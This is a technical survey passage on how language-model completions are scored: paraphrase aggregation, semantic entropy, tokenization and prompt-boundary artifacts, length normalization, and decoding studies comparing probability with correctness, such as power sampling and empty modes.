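*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) takes a milder approach, using prompts with consistent formatting and spacing to keep trivial variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS" from competing. This can work for differences in formatting, but it doesn't address synonyms such as "refused" and "declined".

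### Scoring several wordings

A more direct correction is to score several wordings of each option and combine the scores. The outcome depends on how one combines them, as the shutdown example shows when every listed word counts as agreement or refusal.

| Rule | Agreement | Refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obvious word each | 0.10 | 0.05 | agreement, 2 to 1 |
| Best word | 0.10 | 0.08 | agreement, 1.25 to 1 |
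| Average over the words | 0.10 | 0.06 | agreement, 1.7 to 1 |
| Sum over the words | 0.10 | 0.30 | refusal, 3 to 1 |

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) present a method called ParaEval in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* Another language model writes about five paraphrases of every answer option, right and wrong, and each option gets the score of its most probable version.

ParaEval was tested on models that should have learned the same facts. One small English model was trained on ordinary English text, and another on text that a model had translated into Spanish and back, which stated the same facts in different words. Plain scoring put the first model ahead by 2.3 points on the easier ARC questions and by 4.4 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. ParaEval cut the ARC gap to 0.1 points and put the second model ahead by 1.3 points on HellaSwag. In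 a similar comparison of English and Spanish models, a mutual-information correction narrowed the gap on the easier ARC questions only from 5.3 points to 4.4.

Janeiro and colleagues also report that rewording only the correct answers raised accuracy on ARC by about 8 to 14 points. This overstates the effect of wording, because replacing each correct answer with its highest-scoring paraphrase while leaving the wrong answers alone can only raise accuracy. When they reworded every option the same way, some scores fell. The ordinary English model lost about 3 points on HellaSwag, and Janeiro and colleagues suspect that badly phrased wrong options, which were easy to dismiss, had inflated its original score.

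The maximum suits their question of whether a model has a fact in any form, since one good wording is enough to show it. They reject sums and averages, arguing that both would measure robustness across phrasings. An average does, since a single strange paraphrase can lower it. But a sum estimates the total probability of the meaning, which determines how often the meaning appears in samples, and a few common wordings can supply most of that total. A study of what a model tends to write should therefore use a sum.

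A sum over wordings depends on how many the researcher thinks of, so listing five for refusal and one for agreement can produce a preference for refusal by itself. A sum can also count some texts twice, because the probability of continuing with "refused" already includes every continuation that begins "refused to comply". Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the probabilities of a set of strings add up to at most one if no string is the beginning of another.

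### Grouping samples by meaning

A researcher can sample wordings from the model and group them by meaning, instead of guessing the wordings in advance. Most work that does this aims to detect when a model is unsure of an answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an opinion question on which a small model's answers all take the same stance, while its token probabilities are spread over many phrasings. Judged by token probabilities alone, the model would wrongly appear undecided.

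The best-known method is semantic entropy. *CoE* (2026) sets out the version that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024. The researcher samples several answers, puts two answers in the same group if each one entails the other, and computes the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = − Σ P(group) × log P(group)

In the shutdown example, excluding the 60% of continuations that don't settle whether the model refuses or agrees, the entropy is 2.52 bits over the six remaining words but only 0.81 bits over the two meanings. Most of the apparent uncertainty was therefore about wording. Semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings, doesn't show which meaning is more probable. It is the same for a model that refuses three times in four as for one that agrees three times in four. The probabilities of the meaning groups are the useful numbers for studying dispositions, and the method already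 computes them.

The simplest estimate of a meaning's probability is the share of samples that express it. *CoE* instead adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings after adjusting them for length, so the values it adds are no longer the chances of generating those strings. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds up unadjusted probabilities, but only over the answers that appeared in the samples. For short answers, these may cover nearly all of the probability. Long texts almost never repeat, so the sampled strings hold a tiny fraction of each meaning's probability, and counting samples is safer.

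All of these estimates depend on a program that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) show that the usual programs can do this badly. They compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. A general-purpose program for comparing sentences made the opposite mistake, giving 0.91 to pairs in which only the key fact differed. Splitting paraphrases into separate groups overstates a model's uncertainty, while merging different meanings understates it (*Embedding Semantic Entropy*, 2026).

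Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on a model's own answers to factual questions, treating all correct answers to a question as equivalent and any incorrect one as different. Using it in existing methods made them better at telling right answers from wrong in 120 of 126 tests. The best version scored 0.76 on average, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method (0.5 is chance). But the training needs a correct answer, so it doesn't carry over directly to a story about an AI facing shutdown.

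Sorting answers into groups also assumes that two answers either mean the same thing or don't, and that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. But small differences between paraphrases can add up, so that A and C don't match. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* compares each new answer with one representative of each group, so in such cases the grouping can depend on which answer came first.

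Other methods use a numerical threshold to form groups. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), a low threshold requires close agreement and a high one allows broad groups. There may be no correct threshold. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases are often similar in meaning without being identical and that they carry different amounts of information, so there is no reason to expect a model to give them similar probabilities.

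The five words for refusal in the shutdown example illustrate this. An AI that objects or protests may still comply. If only "resisted", "declined" and "refused" count as refusal, the total falls from 0.30 to 0.18, and refusal is still more likely than agreement, but less than twice as likely. If only "refused" counts, agreement is more likely.

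## How tokenization distorts scores for candidate completions

A candidate completion's score depends on how software splits the text into tokens, as well as on the wording. Two strings that look identical can reach the model as different token sequences and get very different probabilities.

### One string, many token sequences

A tokenizer is the program that turns text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For any text it returns one standard sequence, but other sequences usually spell the same text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary with the six entries a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The word "cab" can be a single token, or c + ab, ca + b, or c + a + b. A model gives some probability to all four sequences, and a reader would see the same word whichever one it generated. The probability of the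 text is therefore a sum:

P(string) = Σ P(token sequence), over all token sequences that spell the string

The number of token sequences that spell a text grows exponentially with its length, so evaluation software normally scores only the standard sequence, which is the one the tokenizer produces. This leaves out the probability of the other sequences and makes the score slightly too low. Much larger errors occur when the software accidentally scores a non-standard sequence, because that sequence appeared rarely or never in the model's training data.

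Spaces cause most of these problems. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the same word is encoded differently with and without a space before it, and the model learns about each form separately. Land and Meister (2026) point out that cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer, uses two different tokens for "to" in "to be or not to be", because only the second follows a space. The two forms may also split differently. For example, " together" can be one token while "together" becomes "to" and "gether". In cl100k, 5,178 words are a single token in one form and two or more in the other.

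### A space at the end of the prompt

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model assigned a probability of 0.98 to the token " one" and completed the proverb about the one-eyed man. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and greedy decoding produced "ills of the world are seen".

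The new number cannot be right as a statement about characters. By the chain rule:

P(" one" | prompt) = P(" " | prompt) × P("one" | prompt plus space)

The left side is about 0.98 and neither factor on the right can exceed 1, so "one" should have a probability of at least about 0.98 after the space. The model's probability is about two million times too small because the tokenizer nearly always merged the space with the next word in the training text, so the model had rarely seen a separate space token followed by "one".

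Vieira and colleagues call this the prompt boundary problem, and their definition applies directly to scoring. The candidates " one" and " ills" both begin with a space. Moving that space into the prompt should leave the odds between them unchanged, but in GPT-2 it reverses them.

Scores can also be distorted when a prompt stops in the middle of a word, inside a run of spaces, or between two punctuation marks that usually share a token, according to *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper measured the effect on programming tasks by counting how often the completed program passed its tests. StarCoder, a code model, succeeded on 30% of Python tasks when the prompt stopped mid-word and on 53% when the prompt was cut back to the last full word, although the shorter prompt contained less information. For LLaMA 7B, a general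 model from Meta, the figures were 13% and 26%. These results are for generated text, and the effect on scored completions could differ in size, but both procedures use the same next-token probabilities.

A common repair is token healing, which Vieira and colleagues credit to Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023). It removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to begin with the removed characters. In the proverb, it removes the lone space, and the most probable token that starts with a space is " one". Removing one token is not always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Healing removes only the "l", and the most probable token beginning with "l" is "l" again, so the model still produces "worlwide".

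The method of Athiwaratkun and colleagues can step back further. It raised StarCoder's success on the mid-word prompts from 30% to 57% and barely changed the results on the control prompts. Vieira and colleagues propose a more general algorithm that looks for all the probable token sequences whose text begins with the prompt's characters, wherever the last token ends. For "Hello, worl", the sequence ending in " world" has about 98% of the total probability. Dividing the total for "Hello, world" by the total for "Hello, worl" gives a proper probability for the letter "d".

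### Words that begin other words

A leading space marks where a word starts, but nothing in the word's own tokens marks where it ends. Oh and Schuler (2024) show in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* that this breaks the usual way of computing a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

Their proof uses only two tokens. Suppose a model is certain that the next token is " mat" and that the one after it is "ron". The word "mat" then gets a probability of 1, and "matron" gets 1 × 1 = 1. These add up to 2, which is impossible for mutually exclusive outcomes. The error comes from treating the probability of the token " mat" as the probability of the word "mat", when it also covers every longer word that starts with that token.

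If a tokenizer splits " matron" into " mat" and "ron", "mat" can never score below "matron", even after "I was a", where only "matron" makes sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that " mat" has a probability of 0.002 in that context and that "ron" follows it 90% of the time. "Matron" then scores 0.0018, less than "mat", although most of the probability counted for "mat" belongs to "matron".

Oh and Schuler's fix gives each word the probability of the space after it and takes away the probability of the space before it:

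corrected P(word) = P(word's tokens) × P(next token starts with a space | text including the word) / P(first token starts with a space | text before the word)

If a space follows "mat" 8% of the time and "matron" 95% of the time, the products are 0.00016 and 0.00171. The division doesn't affect the comparison, because the two words share the same preceding text and so have the same divisor. "Matron" is now more than ten times as probable as "mat".

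The correction hardly changes the total for a whole sentence, because it moves surprise between neighboring words and only the last space is left over. It matters when a researcher scores a single word. Oh and Schuler applied it to GPT-2 models and sentences in which a missing comma leads the reader to a wrong first interpretation. The models strongly expected a comma after one word, and the standard calculation assigned the surprise of its absence to the next word. Moving that surprise back to the earlier word lowered the predicted slowdown of human readers over the two words after the critical one. The decrease was statistically significant in all but one of the comparisons.

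It is less clear whether the correction makes a model's surprisal a better predictor of reading times in ordinary text. Oh and Schuler found that it worsened the fit, while a concurrent study by Pimentel and Meister found small improvements on the same two collections of reading times. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the studies used different statistical models. Neither result affects the argument that the uncorrected probabilities are inconsistent, since a miscalculated quantity can still happen to correlate better with human behavior.

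For candidate completions, a simpler remedy is often to add the same ending to each one, such as a period or a line break, so that the score accounts for the word being finished. But the score then also depends on how likely the sentence is to end there, so the ending has to be natural for every candidate.

### Tokenizing the prompt and completion together or apart

A script for direct scoring receives a prompt and a completion as separate strings. It can tokenize them separately and join the tokens, or join the strings and tokenize the result. If the prompt is "The AI " with a trailing space and the completion is "refused to comply", tokenizing them separately leaves the space as its own token, which causes the prompt boundary problem.

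Tokenizing the prompt and completion together avoids that token, but the script then has to decide where the completion starts. For the prompt "The AI " and the completion "refused to comply", the joint tokens are "The", " AI", " refused", " to" and " comply". The token " refused" contains both the prompt's final space and the completion's first word. If the script tokenizes the prompt alone, counts three tokens ("The", " AI" and the space) and skips that many, it starts scoring at " to" and leaves out the verb. If the rival completion is "agreed to comply", the script compares only how predictable "to comply" is after each verb, and the result may look reasonable.

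Ending the prompt without a space and starting each completion with one removes both problems for ordinary words, but not for punctuation. In Python code, a closing parenthesis and a colon often form one token, and a prompt that ends between them splits it. When Athiwaratkun and colleagues cut prompts inside punctuation, StarCoder's success rate on Python tasks was 45%, compared with 58% for the control prompts.

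Researchers who need only the odds between two candidates can also avoid the boundary between prompt and completion by tokenizing the prompt and each candidate as one text, scoring every token, and comparing the total log-probabilities. This works because a completion's log-probability is that of the joined text minus that of the prompt, and the prompt's term is the same for every candidate.

*TokEval*, Meister's (2026) suite for evaluating tokenizers, treats scoring and generation differently. It scores minimal pairs by putting a special start token before each sentence and adding up the log-probabilities of all the sentence's tokens, so no boundary between prompt and completion falls inside the text. For the mathematics and programming tasks, where the model has to write an answer, the suite heals the prompt. It first removes any trailing tokens that don't end where the tokenizer would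 have ended them. It then constrains the model's output until the model has reproduced the removed characters.

### Summing over token sequences or using the standard one

Even when every candidate gets its standard tokens, the score leaves out the other sequences that spell the same text. Two groups measured how much this matters and drew different practical conclusions. Both estimated the full sum by importance sampling. They drew token sequences T₁ to T_K from some distribution Q that is easy to sample from, divided the model's probability for each sequence by its probability under Q, and averaged the results:

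P(string) ≈ (1/K) × Σ P(T_k) / Q(T_k)

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained an English and a German model on news text. They sampled tokenizations from the tokenizer's own distribution, Q, which works only for tokenizers that assign probabilities to their splits. They measured perplexity per word, the exponential of the average surprisal, where lower is better. Summing over tokenizations lowered perplexity by up to 1.9% on abstracts of English scientific papers and 0.9% on German web text, and by much less on text like the training data. They argue that the sum is the right measure because it separates the quality of the model from the quality of the tokenizer.

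Chirkova and colleagues took Q from the language model itself, working through the text roughly a word at a time, so the method works with any tokenizer. They tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, and measured bits per character. Summing over the possible splits usually improved this measure by less than 0.5%. The largest gains for GPT-2 were 2.0% on transcribed speeches and 1.6% on Twitter posts, and the largest for BLOOM was 1.3% on Basque. In a sample of Wikipedia, the standard split had more than 99.9% of the probability for 90% of the words, and less than half for only 0.7%, mostly long or rare words such as "temnospondyls". They conclude that scoring only the standard split is mostly safe, and they provide code for checking unusual cases.

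The two sets of results are closer than the percentages suggest, because perplexity grows exponentially with surprisal, while bits per character grows linearly. A fall in perplexity from about 179 to 176 on the scientific abstracts reduces the surprisal per word from 5.19 to 5.17 (in natural logarithms), or about 0.4%. On the same scale, Cao and Rimell's largest effect is smaller than Chirkova and colleagues' largest. They disagree mainly about whether an effect of that size justifies changing the standard procedure.

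Even a small percentage gap can affect a close comparison between candidate completions. GPT-2's gap on Twitter posts was 0.031 bits per character, which over 100 characters adds up to 3.1 bits, or a factor of about eight in probability. On Wikipedia the gap was 0.005 bits per character, or a factor of about 1.4 over the same length. The odds between two candidates stay the same if both are underscored by the same amount, so the risk is in pairs where only one candidate contains a rare name or an unusual spelling.

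The sum over tokenizations is also easy to estimate badly. On the German web text, Cao and Rimell's simplest sampling method gave a perplexity of 207, worse than the 194 from the standard sequence alone. The true sum can't give a worse perplexity, since the standard sequence is one of its terms. The samples had missed the sequences that contribute most to the sum, and the estimates improved once the samples always included the standard sequence.

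Summing probabilities cannot undo the effects that tokenization had during training. Meister cites a 2025 study by Pietro Lesci and colleagues, which found that giving a string its own token, instead of splitting it into two, can raise the probability a model assigns to it by up to 17 times. A common word and a rare synonym may therefore differ in score partly because only one of them has its own token. Land and Meister changed the tokenizer to mark word boundaries explicitly, so that whole words no longer need separate vocabulary entries with and without a space. Small English and Russian models trained with this tokenizer predicted text slightly better, by about 1% or less in most cases for English, while the Korean models showed no significant change.

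### Dividing by length

Total log-probabilities tend to favor short candidates, so researchers often divide the total by the number of tokens, characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text). The choice of unit can change which candidate scores highest. Suppose completion A has a total of −6.0 over three tokens and 18 characters, and completion B has −7.5 over five tokens and 20 characters. Five of B's characters are accented letters, which take two bytes each in the usual encoding, so A has 18 bytes and B has 25. B then scores higher per token and per byte, but A scores higher per character.

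| Score | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −6.0 | −7.5 | A |
| Mean per token | −2.0 | −1.5 | B |
| Mean per character | −0.33 | −0.38 | A |
| Mean per byte | −0.33 | −0.30 | B |

The sums imply that A is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as B, so plain sampling will produce A about 4.5 times as often. The means measure how surprising each text is per unit of length, which is also what studies measure when they score base models' dispositions with normalized log-probabilities.

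Easily predicted tokens can inflate the per-token mean. When a tokenizer splits a rare name into several pieces, the first pieces usually account for most of the surprise and the last ones are nearly certain, which pulls the average up. Extending a candidate with obvious words has the same effect. If B gains a sixth token with a log-probability of −0.1, its total falls to −7.6 but its mean rises from −1.5 to −1.27, so the longer text gets a better score even though it is less probable.

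Per-token means also make it hard to compare models with different tokenizers. If two models give the same text a total of −6.0, one over three tokens and the other over six, their means are −2.0 and −1.0 although their predictions are equally good. Cao and Rimell divide by the number of words separated by spaces for this reason. *TokEval* uses bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(total log-probability) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

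This gives 0.48 for A and 0.43 for B. Counting bytes introduces its own bias when the candidates are in different scripts, since a Latin letter takes one byte, a Chinese character takes three or more, and an emoji takes four.

Bits per byte can also mislead when a tokenizer drops part of the text. Three of Meister's tokenizers lacked 32 of the 256 possible byte values and silently deleted those bytes, so the models never had to predict the deleted characters. One of these characters appeared in about 3% of the test documents but never in a sample of the models' training code. A model with one such tokenizer scored 0.371 bits per byte on code, which looked better than the 0.399 of a model whose tokenizer had the same design and all 256 values, because the first model skipped part of the test.

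Minimal-pair tests usually compare the total log-probabilities of the two sentences, without adjusting for differences in token count. *TokEval* follows this convention for BLiMP, a set of English minimal pairs testing grammar. Meister trained models of the same size and design on the same text with 46 tokenizer configurations, and BLiMP accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 84.1%. The most accurate model was among the worst at predicting held-out text, at 0.736 bits per byte, while a model with a more conventional tokenizer reached 0.713 bits per byte and 82.0% accuracy. Since each model was trained separately, the tokenizer may have changed what the model learned as well as how the test scored it.

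No length correction always helps in multiple-choice tests. In the experiments of Holtzman and colleagues, dividing the log-probability by length helped the largest GPT-3 on OpenBookQA and hurt it on CommonsenseQA. For estimating what a model tends to write, the summed log-probability is the better starting point, because a long text is less likely to appear word for word. The sum penalizes meanings that take many words to express, but adding up the probabilities of several wordings handles this better than dividing by length.

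### Checking for tokenization artifacts

The easiest check is to print the tokens of each prompt joined with its completion. The prompt's tokens should be the same for all candidates, and each completion should start at the beginning of a token. This catches the unscored verb in the shutdown example, which no summary statistic would show.

Next, the researcher can move the space from the start of the completions to the end of the prompt and score them again. If the odds change a lot, the model is sensitive to the boundary, and the scores with the space in the completions are more reliable. The researcher can also score each prompt and completion as one joined text. If these scores rank the candidates differently from the completion scores, the script has probably split the text in the wrong place or normalized by length in only one of the calculations.

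If the ranking of candidates depends on whether the researcher sums or averages their token log probabilities, the disagreement is about length. The researcher can check whether the preference remains by rewriting the candidates to have equal numbers of tokens and bytes without changing their meaning. For candidates with rare words, adding up the probabilities of different token sequences that spell the same text can show whether the probability omitted by scoring only one sequence is larger than the gap between the candidates' scores.

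Sampling is a more direct test for short completions. If " refused" has a scored probability of 0.05, about 50 of 1,000 samples at temperature 1 should begin with exactly those characters, give or take about 14. This count depends only on the characters, so a clear mismatch points to tokenization, the decoding settings or a bug. If the count matches but refusals of all kinds are far more common than 5%, the difference comes from other wordings. The test can't detect prompt errors such as a trailing space, which distort the samples and the score in the same way, so the researcher has to check the boundary between prompt and completion first.

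## Decoding experiments: whether more probable outputs are better outputs

A candidate's log-probability can be free of tokenization errors and still be a poor guide to the text's quality. Researchers test whether more probable text is better by keeping a model fixed and changing the decoding rule, so that it writes more or less probable text. If probability tracked quality, the rules that find more probable text would give better translations, stories and answers.

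### Empty translations and repetitive stories

Beam search can miss the most probable text, so when its output is bad, the cause could be either the search or the model. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) ruled out search errors in machine translation by using a search that always finds the most probable translation. Adding a token can't raise a text's probability, so their search can drop any unfinished text that is already less probable than the best finished one, which removes enough candidates to make exact search practical. On an English–German news test, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, repeated the search with a Chinese–English model and got 57.7%.

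Ari Holtzman, Jan Buys and others (2020) documented a different failure in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. GPT-2 tended to repeat the same phrases when decoded with beam search, and they proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued more generally that the mode, the single most probable translation, is an inadequate summary of a translation model, because the model gives it so little probability that it rarely appears in a sample.

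### A good model with a bad mode

Researchers mostly attributed these failures to the models or to the search for a mode, but Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a useless mode if its training data contain a little noise. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples instead have one of 10 equally common bad outputs, such as an empty line. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has probability ε/10, so the mode is a good translation as long as ε is below one third.

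Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. By the same calculation, the most probable abstract is good only if ε is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the most probable abstract is bad, although sampling from the model would produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion draws.

Other kinds of noise do the opposite. If a model of 100-word stories misspells each word with probability 0.1, its most probable story has no errors, but a sampled story has ten on average and is free of errors about once in 38,000 draws. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the chance of an error-free story, but that is the chance that every word is wrong.)

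To see how often real models have empty modes, Yoshida and colleagues adapted the exact search to the base model LLaMA 7B and two post-trained versions of it, Alpaca and Guanaco. They gave each model 1,000 instructions. Alpaca and Guanaco received them in the formats they were trained on, and LLaMA 7B, which had no instruction training, received them in Alpaca's format.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode |
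|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation model | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 further trained on short stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA 7B (base) | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (post-trained) | 16% |
| Guanaco (post-trained) | 7.7% |

LLaMA had a non-empty mode for only a few prompts, mostly factual questions with a single answer. Open-ended requests, which have many good responses, tended to have empty modes even in the post-trained models. In translation, longer sentences had empty modes more often, even though the model gave them a lower probability of an empty translation. The noise account predicts both results, since the number of good translations grows with length faster than the probability of an empty one falls. The data do not rule out that training errors also contribute, and Yoshida and colleagues don't claim that real models fit their data perfectly.

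Their remedy is to search for the most probable text that has some required property. At fixed lengths of up to 12 tokens, the modes of the translation and story models were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length allowed a full sentence. Fixing the length would not be enough for LLaMA, whose mode often repeated the prompt, so they used an approximate search guided by a classifier that steers away from bad outputs. This gave reasonable responses, although LLaMA had no instruction training.

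The result counters the claim that modes are inherently bad text. It gives less support for using the mode to describe the model, because the researcher chooses the property, and the model may still almost never write the most probable text with that property.

### Four ways to compare probability with correctness

Zenn and Geiping tested eight decoding methods on questions with checkable answers, where output quality can be measured more exactly. Beam search and best-of-N (draw N samples and keep the most probable) search for the most probable output. Two others approximate the power distribution. The remaining four change the next-token probabilities: low temperature, top-k, top-p, and a rule that drops every token below a fixed probability.

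The six benchmarks were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU, MedQA (medical exam questions), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following instructions about the form of an answer). The paper lists 14 models, though it gives the total as 12 in one place. Eight are Qwen3 models, four are Qwen2.5 and two are Olmo 3. Half are base models and half are post-trained.

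Zenn and Geiping measured the relationship between probability and correctness at four levels.

| Level | Held fixed | Compared |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | model, method and settings | answers to different questions |
| Within a method | model, method and benchmark | settings, such as the temperature |
| Across methods | model and benchmark | decoding methods |
| Within a prompt | model, method and question | 32 answers to the same question |

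**Within a dataset.** They sorted the answers by log-probability into ten equal groups and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500 and weaker but positive on four other benchmarks. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the correlation across individual answers can be modest even when the correlation across group averages is nearly perfect. Rank correlations across individual answers showed the same pattern but were less extreme, and dividing log-probability by answer length barely changed them. The decoding method made little difference.

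IFEval was the exception. All the base model families had negative correlations on it, so their more probable answers were less likely to follow the instructions, while the post-trained models had small positive correlations. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen too little text in which someone follows instructions, or may have trouble telling a likely completion that follows the instructions from a likely one that breaks them. Post-training may not be the only cause of the difference, because the post-trained models received their prompts in a chat format and the base models did not.

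The positive correlations could arise simply because some questions are easier than others, and easy questions tend to get answers that are both predictable and right. Probability would then indicate which questions a model can answer, but not which of two answers to the same question is better. The correlation was also stronger where accuracy was higher.

Changing a decoding method's settings almost always changed how probable its output was, but the more probable output was less accurate about as often as it was more accurate. Zenn and Geiping compared only the two extreme settings of each method, so they would have missed any case where accuracy rises and then falls between them.

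The baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.25, and every other method was given its best setting for each model and benchmark. This favors the other methods, since nobody knows the best setting in advance. Many produced text that was both more probable and more accurate, especially on MATH500, but none reliably beat the baseline on all the benchmarks. The power methods consistently found more probable text, but it was not always more correct. Methods that change one token at a time often produced text that was less probable but more correct. The baseline already favors probable tokens, so this comparison doesn't show whether lowering the temperature from 1 helps.

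The within-prompt test measured the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness across 32 answers to each question, sampled at a temperature of 0.25. The correlations were spread symmetrically around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. They tended to be more positive for questions the model usually got right, though they overlapped a great deal with the correlations for other questions.

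A formula in the paper connects this last result to the decoding results. For the power distribution with exponent α:

d/dα P(correct) = Cov(correct, log p)

The covariance is over the answers to one prompt, drawn from the power distribution. Raising α a little therefore improves accuracy on prompts where the correct answers tend to be more probable, and reduces it where they tend to be less probable. The measured correlations are only an approximate guide to this covariance, because at a temperature of 0.25 a model mostly produces its more probable answers, and this narrower range can hide a relationship.

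### Claims for power sampling

Power sampling relies on the assumption that the more probable of several answers to a prompt tends to be right more often, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) states explicitly. That paper shares its main title with the original work by Karan and Du (2025), who claim that sampling from a base model's power distribution nearly matches, and sometimes beats, training the model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

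Their method generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new version with a probability that depends on how the two versions compare under the power distribution. It repeats the rewrite and comparison ten times before moving to the next block. With α = 4, this generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives their accuracy on MATH500.

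| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Favoring probable text clearly helped here, but most of the gain came from lowering the temperature, which accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math. Karan and Du call all three models base models, although the third is instruction-tuned. They note that maximizing probability is not necessarily best for reasoning, and accuracy in their experiments was highest at an intermediate α.

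*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling independently and found a smaller gain. On MATH500, power sampling beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, but versions trained with reinforcement learning scored about 10 points higher than the base models did with power sampling. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 16.7% of the 2024 problems with it and 20.0% with ordinary sampling. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Beam search had earlier caused the same failure in GPT-2.

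Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better answers were already more probable under the base model. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write its own answers, but where its most probable next token differed from that of its reinforcement-trained version, at about 4% of positions, they inserted the trained model's choice. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. In another version, they kept the trained model's usual opening word, "Alright", but otherwise inserted the base model's top token at the points of disagreement, and accuracy was only 14.7%. Much of the improvement therefore came from tokens that the base model did not rank first.

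Researchers also disagree about whether power sampling is better than keeping the most probable of several samples (best-of-N). *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which introduced a faster version of power sampling, reports that best-of-32 was consistently worse. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that best-of-N often matched or beat *Power-SMC* (2026), another fast version. Zenn and Geiping found no consistent difference in accuracy between best-of-N and the two fast methods. *A Critical Look* also concludes that sharpening helps only when the underlying model is fairly good at the task, which fits the finding that probability and correctness are more closely related where accuracy is higher.

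### Weighting answers by their probability

One way to use several samples is to take a majority vote over their final answers. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that power sampling with α = 4 made an eight-sample vote less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. In the setting the paper examined closely, power sampling nevertheless raised the total probability of correct solutions.

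An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose four solutions, each with probability 0.10, lead to the right answer. One solution with probability 0.22 leads to a wrong answer, and the remaining 0.38 is spread over thousands of rare solutions with various other answers. The right answer has 40% of the probability and wins a large vote. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling gives the right answer about 45% and the wrong one about 55%. A single sample is then more likely to be right than before, but a large vote will usually be wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to this effect, in which sharpening favors the most probable single solution over the answer with the most total probability.

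Zenn and Geiping got similar results. Voting over samples from the power distribution mostly improved accuracy on MATH500 and mostly lowered it on GPQA and MMLU. With ordinary low-temperature samples, weighting each vote by the sample's probability mostly did worse than counting votes equally. Sampling already produces probable answers more often, so the weighting counts probability twice. For samples drawn at temperature 1, this amounts to voting under a power distribution with α = 2.

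Weighting by probability works better when the goal is to measure a model's uncertainty. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) estimate how far a model's answer differs in meaning from other answers it might have given. The usual method draws ten samples, but when answers are only a few tokens long, 30–50% of the samples are duplicates. Fadeeva and colleagues instead take the ten answers that beam search finds and weight each by its probability. Beam search lists each answer only once, so the weights are needed to account for how often the model would give it.

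On six sets of short questions, the weighted estimates were better at flagging poor answers, though often by little. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal, one such method's score rose from 0.505 to 0.543 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.477 to 0.478 for the base version of Qwen3 8B. On the two question sets where Fadeeva and colleagues examined answer length, the advantage disappeared at about seven tokens. Their result is compatible with the poor performance of weighted voting, because a set of probable answers can show that a model is unsure without showing which answer is right.

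### Calling the higher-scored completion the favorite

When a model scores one completion of a prompt higher than another, plain sampling would produce that exact text more often than the other. A researcher can say that the model "really" favors the higher-scored completion in this sense, but the score does not show that the model would usually write something like it. For example, LLaMA 7B scores the empty text above any other response to 70.7% of instructions, but this does not mean that it would usually leave them unanswered.

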